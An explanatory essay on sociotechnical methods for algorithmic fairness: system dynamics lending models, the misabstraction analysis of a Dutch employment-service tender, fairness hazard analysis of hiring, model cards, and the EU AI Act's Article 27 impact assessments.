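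The group starts with a causal loop diagram, in which arrows connect quantities that affect each other. An arrow has a plus sign if the two quantities move in the same direction and a minus sign if they move in opposite directions. In a lending example, one loop reinforces itself, because people who make their payments raise their group's average credit score, and its members then receive more loans and make more payments. A second loop dampens change, because defaults lower the average score, and the group's members then receive fewer loans and have fewer chances to default. A training dataset is usually a snapshot, so it shows neither loop.

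The group can then add numbers. Let O be the number of borrowers, r the number of people who receive a loan each year, p the number who finish repaying and f the number who default. Then

O(t) = O(0) + ∫(r − p − f) dt.

In *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary*, Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) calculate the number of people who finish repaying their loans each year as p = O × x/y, where O is the number of borrowers, x is the probability of repayment and y is the average length of a loan in years. With 1,000 borrowers, an 80% chance of repayment and five-year loans, 160 people finish repaying each year. If the same formula applies to defaults, with a 20% chance of default, 40 people default each year, and the lender keeps the total at 1,000 by making 200 new loans a year.

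The diagram marks the edge of the model with clouds. New borrowers come out of one cloud, and people who repay or default go into others. The simple lending model therefore assumes an endless supply of applicants and no further effect from anyone who leaves. Practitioners call questioning these assumptions "challenging the clouds". Suppose someone in the room has defaulted and says that nobody would lend to them for seven years. If this is typical, 40 defaults a year keep 280 people shut out of borrowing at any time. That is 14% of a group of 2,000 adults, so the supply of applicants is not endless.

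Martin and colleagues think that the makers of the American health tool would probably have avoided using cost as a proxy for need if Black patients had helped define the problem. This is plausible, since people who struggle to get care know that low spending can hide serious illness. But nobody has tested it, and the patients would have needed to know that the makers planned to use cost.

The method's history shows why it matters who takes part. The engineer Jay Forrester developed system dynamics in the 1950s and later used it to model cities. Critics objected that the city model reflected his team's views and neglected those of residents. Practitioners responded by inviting others to help build the models. This helps only if the people invited have different experience from the original modelers.

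### Omissions in a specification

Government agencies often buy their software, so a contract can fix the boundary before any designer starts work. de Troya and colleagues developed a method for checking such documents. They define a misabstraction as a representation that omits critical context and causes problems when it is put back into the setting it describes. To analyse one, they specify five things:

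1. The frame, meaning the part of the system in which the omission occurs.
2. The contextual factor that is missing.
3. The mismatch this creates between what designers know and what happens where people use the system.
4. The resulting limitation of the system.
5. The consequence, including effects in other frames.

They use four frames. Their algorithmic frame covers the model, its data and its performance measures, so it is wider than Selbst and colleagues' algorithmic frame. They divide the social side into an operational frame (the people who use the system), an organisational frame (management, design work and complaints) and an institutional frame (laws and social norms).

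De Troya and colleagues applied the method to a tender from the UWV, the Dutch public employment service, for a system to match jobseekers with vacancies by their skills. The tender had 17 documents, six of them about what the system had to do. The analysis found a gap in every frame:

| Frame | Missing from the tender | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | A measure of how good the matches are, or a minimum standard | The system works worse for some groups, and nobody checks. |
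| Operational | A way for caseworkers to see why the system suggested a match | Caseworkers cannot give useful feedback, so discrimination goes unnoticed. |
| Organisational | A way for jobseekers to complain about their matches | Some jobseekers give up, and staff cannot explain the results to others. |
| Institutional | Any mention of discrimination law | The supplier has no contractual duty to test for bias. |

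One gap can lead to another. If the contract does not mention discrimination, the supplier may skip a bias test, and some jobseekers may then see worse vacancies without knowing it. The tender covered privacy and security in detail, so the agency was clearly able to write legal duties into a specification.

A tender doesn't record everything an agency will do. De Troya and colleagues accept that the UWV may already have had a complaints procedure, and discrimination law applies whether or not a contract mentions it. Nobody had built the system yet, so the harms were predictions. But this is also the easiest time to act, because the agency could close most of these gaps by adding a few paragraphs to the tender.

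The five-part recipe provides a structure for describing an omission once someone has noticed it, but it does not specify which factors to look for. De Troya and colleagues found the factors in their case partly because they knew what had gone wrong with other hiring systems.

### Treating unfairness as a safety hazard

Safety engineers try to find hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to an accident, before anyone gets hurt. Broccia, Lelii and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*, adapted this approach to unfair treatment. Their method has four steps:

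- **A.** Draw the whole process, including its people, software, decisions and flows of information.
- **B.** Go through the drawing and list the places where unfairness could arise.
- **C.** Rate the impact and likelihood of each hazard, and identify the first later decision that it would affect.
- **D.** Propose a change to the process for each hazard.

A table combines the two ratings in step C. For example, a likely hazard with moderate impact counts as a medium-high risk. Analysts also record deliberate, justified differences in treatment, such as requiring a driving licence for a driving job, but rate them as no risk.

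Broccia and colleagues tried the method on hiring at an industrial manufacturer with about 2,000 employees and at a Swiss university school with about 150. They interviewed human resources staff, drew a diagram of each hiring process and asked the staff to correct the diagram. Two researchers then searched for hazards separately and compared their lists. They found 15 hazards at the manufacturer, affecting about 27% of the process's elements, and 14 at the school, affecting about 17%.

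Only four of the 29 hazards involved AI. In one, the school uses a language model to write interview questions, which could help candidates who practised with the same model. The other 25 included job descriptions tailored to a favourite, tired reviewers and committees dominated by senior members, all of which an audit of a model would have missed.

The two researchers often noticed different hazards. At the manufacturer, one found 9 and the other 13, with 7 in common, for a total of 15. At the school, they found 14 in total, with 6 in common. Biologists use overlaps like this to estimate how many animals they have not seen. If the researchers worked independently and every hazard was equally easy to spot, the expected total for the manufacturer is 9 × 13/7, or about 17, so they missed about two. The same calculation gives 16.5 for the school. The real totals are probably higher, since some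 hazards are hard for anyone to see in a drawing. The school's staff pointed out one of these, the informal and exceptional cases in what they called the "messy world around these processes".

Three human resources practitioners reviewed the results. The manufacturer's director found most of the hazards realistic, including the risk that a CV's layout would sway reviewers, but rejected a standard application form as too impersonal. The school's staff disagreed that nobody oversaw the process, because one of them already had to sign off each professorship. They liked the proposal that committee members write down their own ratings before a discussion, so that quieter members have a say.

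These reactions show that the method can prompt useful discussion. No job applicants took part, and Broccia and colleagues did not check whether different analysts would give a hazard the same risk rating or measure whether the proposed changes made hiring fairer.

### Documentation and toolkits

In less demanding methods, designers record what they know. Selbst and colleagues recommended that designers describe the intended uses and limits of their code, and pointed to several new formats for doing so. These include the datasheet, which explains how a dataset was made, and the model card, which states what a model is for and how well it performs for different groups.

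In the invented county without buses, a model card could state that the makers had tested the tool only on defendants with no public transport. A city with good transport would then have a reason to check the tool before using it. But this works only if someone at the county realises that the lack of buses matters and someone in the city reads the card.

Software toolkits such as IBM's AI Fairness 360 automate the measurements, but they mostly work within the data frame and cannot supply facts that nobody recorded. In a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which Cursor describes, Hilde Weerts gives the example of a hiring algorithm that selects more men than women. A fairness method can measure the difference, but it cannot determine whether the difference is justified, which population to compare the results with, or what happens to the women who are rejected. Weerts also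 warns that there are "a billion ways" to make an algorithm select equal numbers. An employer could choose the best men and then pick women at random, which would do little to give women a fair chance. The institute advises organisations to include at least a legal expert, a data scientist and someone who knows the field.

Researchers more often study whether responsible AI tools are easy to use than whether they work. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) found only four publications focused on effectiveness. Ease of use can conflict with effectiveness. One publication in the study compared an automated tool with an interactive one and noted that automation saved time but might leave users with less understanding, because they explored less.

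### Compulsory impact assessments

Organisations can ignore all of these methods, but the European Union's AI Act will make one kind of assessment compulsory. Article 27 covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and some banks and insurers. Before they first use a high-risk AI system, they must assess its effect on fundamental rights. They have to describe:

- the process in which they will use the system, for how long and how often
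- which people it is likely to affect and how it could harm them
- how staff will oversee it
- what they will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The UWV's tender lacked several of these things. But Article 27 does not require an organisation to compare the system with an alternative that uses no AI, so it largely fails to address the solutionism trap. It also lets an organisation rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, including one by the system's provider. This saves effort but risks the portability trap, because the organisation itself judges whether two cases are similar.

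The duty was to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as welfare, hiring and credit. Until then, these organisations can start using a system without the assessment, and researchers cannot study what compulsory assessments achieve.

Much will depend on how regulators read the assessments. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights is one of the authorities that protect fundamental rights under the Act. Its policy adviser Tim Peute told Cursor that, after Weerts's report, the institute knows checking for bias alone may not be enough. Amsterdam's Smart Check passed three reviews before its pilot failed, which is a reason for caution.

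### Where should the boundary stop?

Researchers who build on the five traps have published some objections to the account, and a sceptic could add others. One published objection is that a wider model is still an abstraction. Valença and de Souza Santos point out that a classification system assumes it completely covers whatever it describes, which is impossible in a social setting. Selbst and colleagues ask that a model include at least one social element, and a court could meet that minimum by modelling the judge and ignoring the police. De Troya and colleagues leave the question of how much to abstract to future research.

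The best reply is that the right boundary depends on the decision. A designer can stop adding context when no plausible value of a missing factor would change the choice. Suppose a welfare office has to choose between its caseworkers, who needlessly investigate 12% of applicants, and a model that wrongly flags 10%. The office does not know how staff will respond to the model. If they investigate everyone it flags and needlessly investigate at most another 1% of applicants, the total is at most 11%. The model is still better on this measure, so the office can leave staff behavior out of the comparison. If they might add 5%, the total could reach 15%, and the office needs to find out how staff would respond.

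Martin and colleagues recommend a similar test, in which modellers vary uncertain numbers and see whether the system behaves differently. The test gives designers a reason to stop, but it works only for factors that someone has thought of.

### Overlap and hindsight

The traps also overlap. *AI Development for the Public Interest* notes that the framing trap often appears as the portability trap, because a boundary that worked in one place fails in another. Smart Check's trouble with live applications, for example, could count as either trap.

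Overlap between the traps does little harm if designers use them as a checklist, since finding the same mistake twice is better than missing it. It would matter if researchers counted failures by trap to find the most common one, because their totals would depend on how they sorted the unclear cases.

A sceptic could go further and say that almost any failure fits one of the traps in hindsight, because every project leaves out some context that a critic can blame. Suppose 90 out of 100 projects ignore something important about their social setting, and 30 of the 100 turn out to be unfair. If the omissions made no difference, 27 of the 30 unfair projects would still have an omission. Someone who studied only the unfair projects would see a striking pattern, even though 63 of the 70 fair projects would have an omission too.

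One defence is that the five traps are a guide for designers, who don't need a theory that predicts every failure. Some of the claims are also testable. The chest X-ray study followed successes as well as failures, so its results could count against the claim that moving a model always disrupts a fair outcome. De Troya and colleagues made their predictions before anyone built the UWV's system, so a later audit could show whether they were right. More studies of these two kinds would answer the sceptic better than another list of failed projects.

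### Surveillance and false precision

A sceptic could also worry that modelling people requires watching them. For example, to compare how much a wrong flag harms different claimants, a benefits office needs to know their savings. If it demanded bank statements from every claimant, it would intrude on people who had done nothing wrong, and it might later use the statements to look for fraud.

The office can often learn enough from an anonymous survey, without keeping a file on each person. It also matters whom the designer observes. Recording how often each judge overrides a tool makes a powerful official easier to hold to account, whereas recording defendants' family lives gives officials more power over the defendants.

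Adding people to a model can make guesses look like measurements. Selbst and colleagues themselves doubt that anyone can measure human psychology conclusively. The problem is especially likely in system dynamics, because its practitioners include factors they have no data on. Martin and colleagues defend the practice by arguing that leaving a factor out amounts to assuming it has no effect, which is usually a worse guess.

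Reporting a range is more honest than reporting a single number. In the lending example, an 80% chance of repayment led to 280 people being shut out of borrowing. If the true chance could be anywhere from 70% to 90%, the number shut out could range from 420 down to 140. The range shows a lender that the problem is real but its size is uncertain.

### Advice that engineers can use

Several researchers complain that advice to consider the context is too vague to act on. Martin and colleagues note that authors refer to social context as the "sociotechnical puzzle", "complex social reality" or "the broader context" without saying what it is. Broccia and colleagues say that engineers still lack practical methods for analysing fairness in a whole process.

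The later methods partly answer this complaint, because each gives engineers a task, such as drawing the hiring process or checking a tender for a complaints procedure. Even the 2019 paper contains some specific advice, such as stating which decision a fairness guarantee covers.

Engineers can't solve the problem alone. *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness* (Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe, 2021), a review of 310 articles, argues that a purely social approach can also fail if it ignores how the algorithms work. For example, a law against collecting data on gender or ethnicity may protect people's privacy, but it also prevents organisations from checking whether an algorithm treats groups equally. Amsterdam left nationality out of Smart Check's features but needed that information to discover the model's bias.

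### Do these methods change what happens to people?

A designer who notices a problem may have no power to fix it. Wong (2025), in *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work*, describes Francine, a user experience worker at a large software company. She and her colleagues learned that a client was involved in harming migrant families at international borders. Francine and a co-worker drafted a letter objecting to helping this client. An executive's reply amounted to "do your job", and the company hired an outside contractor to do the work. This is one person's account, and the dispute was about a client rather than a biased model. But Wong cites other research in which technology workers faced similar obstacles, and argues that researchers should try to change how companies make decisions and also give individual workers more tools.

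Studies of these methods mostly measure what designers and managers notice. Broccia and colleagues recorded practitioners' opinions, de Troya and colleagues analysed documents, and Martin and colleagues illustrated their diagrams with a simplified lending model. None of them compared what happened to jobseekers, applicants or borrowers with and without the method.

There is better evidence that some of the changes these methods might suggest can help, such as text message reminders for defendants or a better label for the health tool. But this evidence does not show that teams that draw diagrams or list hazards are more likely to find such changes.

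Researchers could test individual changes in a trial. For example, employers could randomly choose the vacancies for which committee members write down their ratings before a discussion. If this raised the share of jobs going to an under-represented group from 30% to 40%, the trial would need about 350 vacancies with the change and 350 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A school with 150 employees could not run such a trial alone, so many employers would have to take part. Testing a whole method such as Fairness Hazard Analysis would be harder, because researchers would have to assign it to some organisations and not others, then wait for each one to redesign its hiring.
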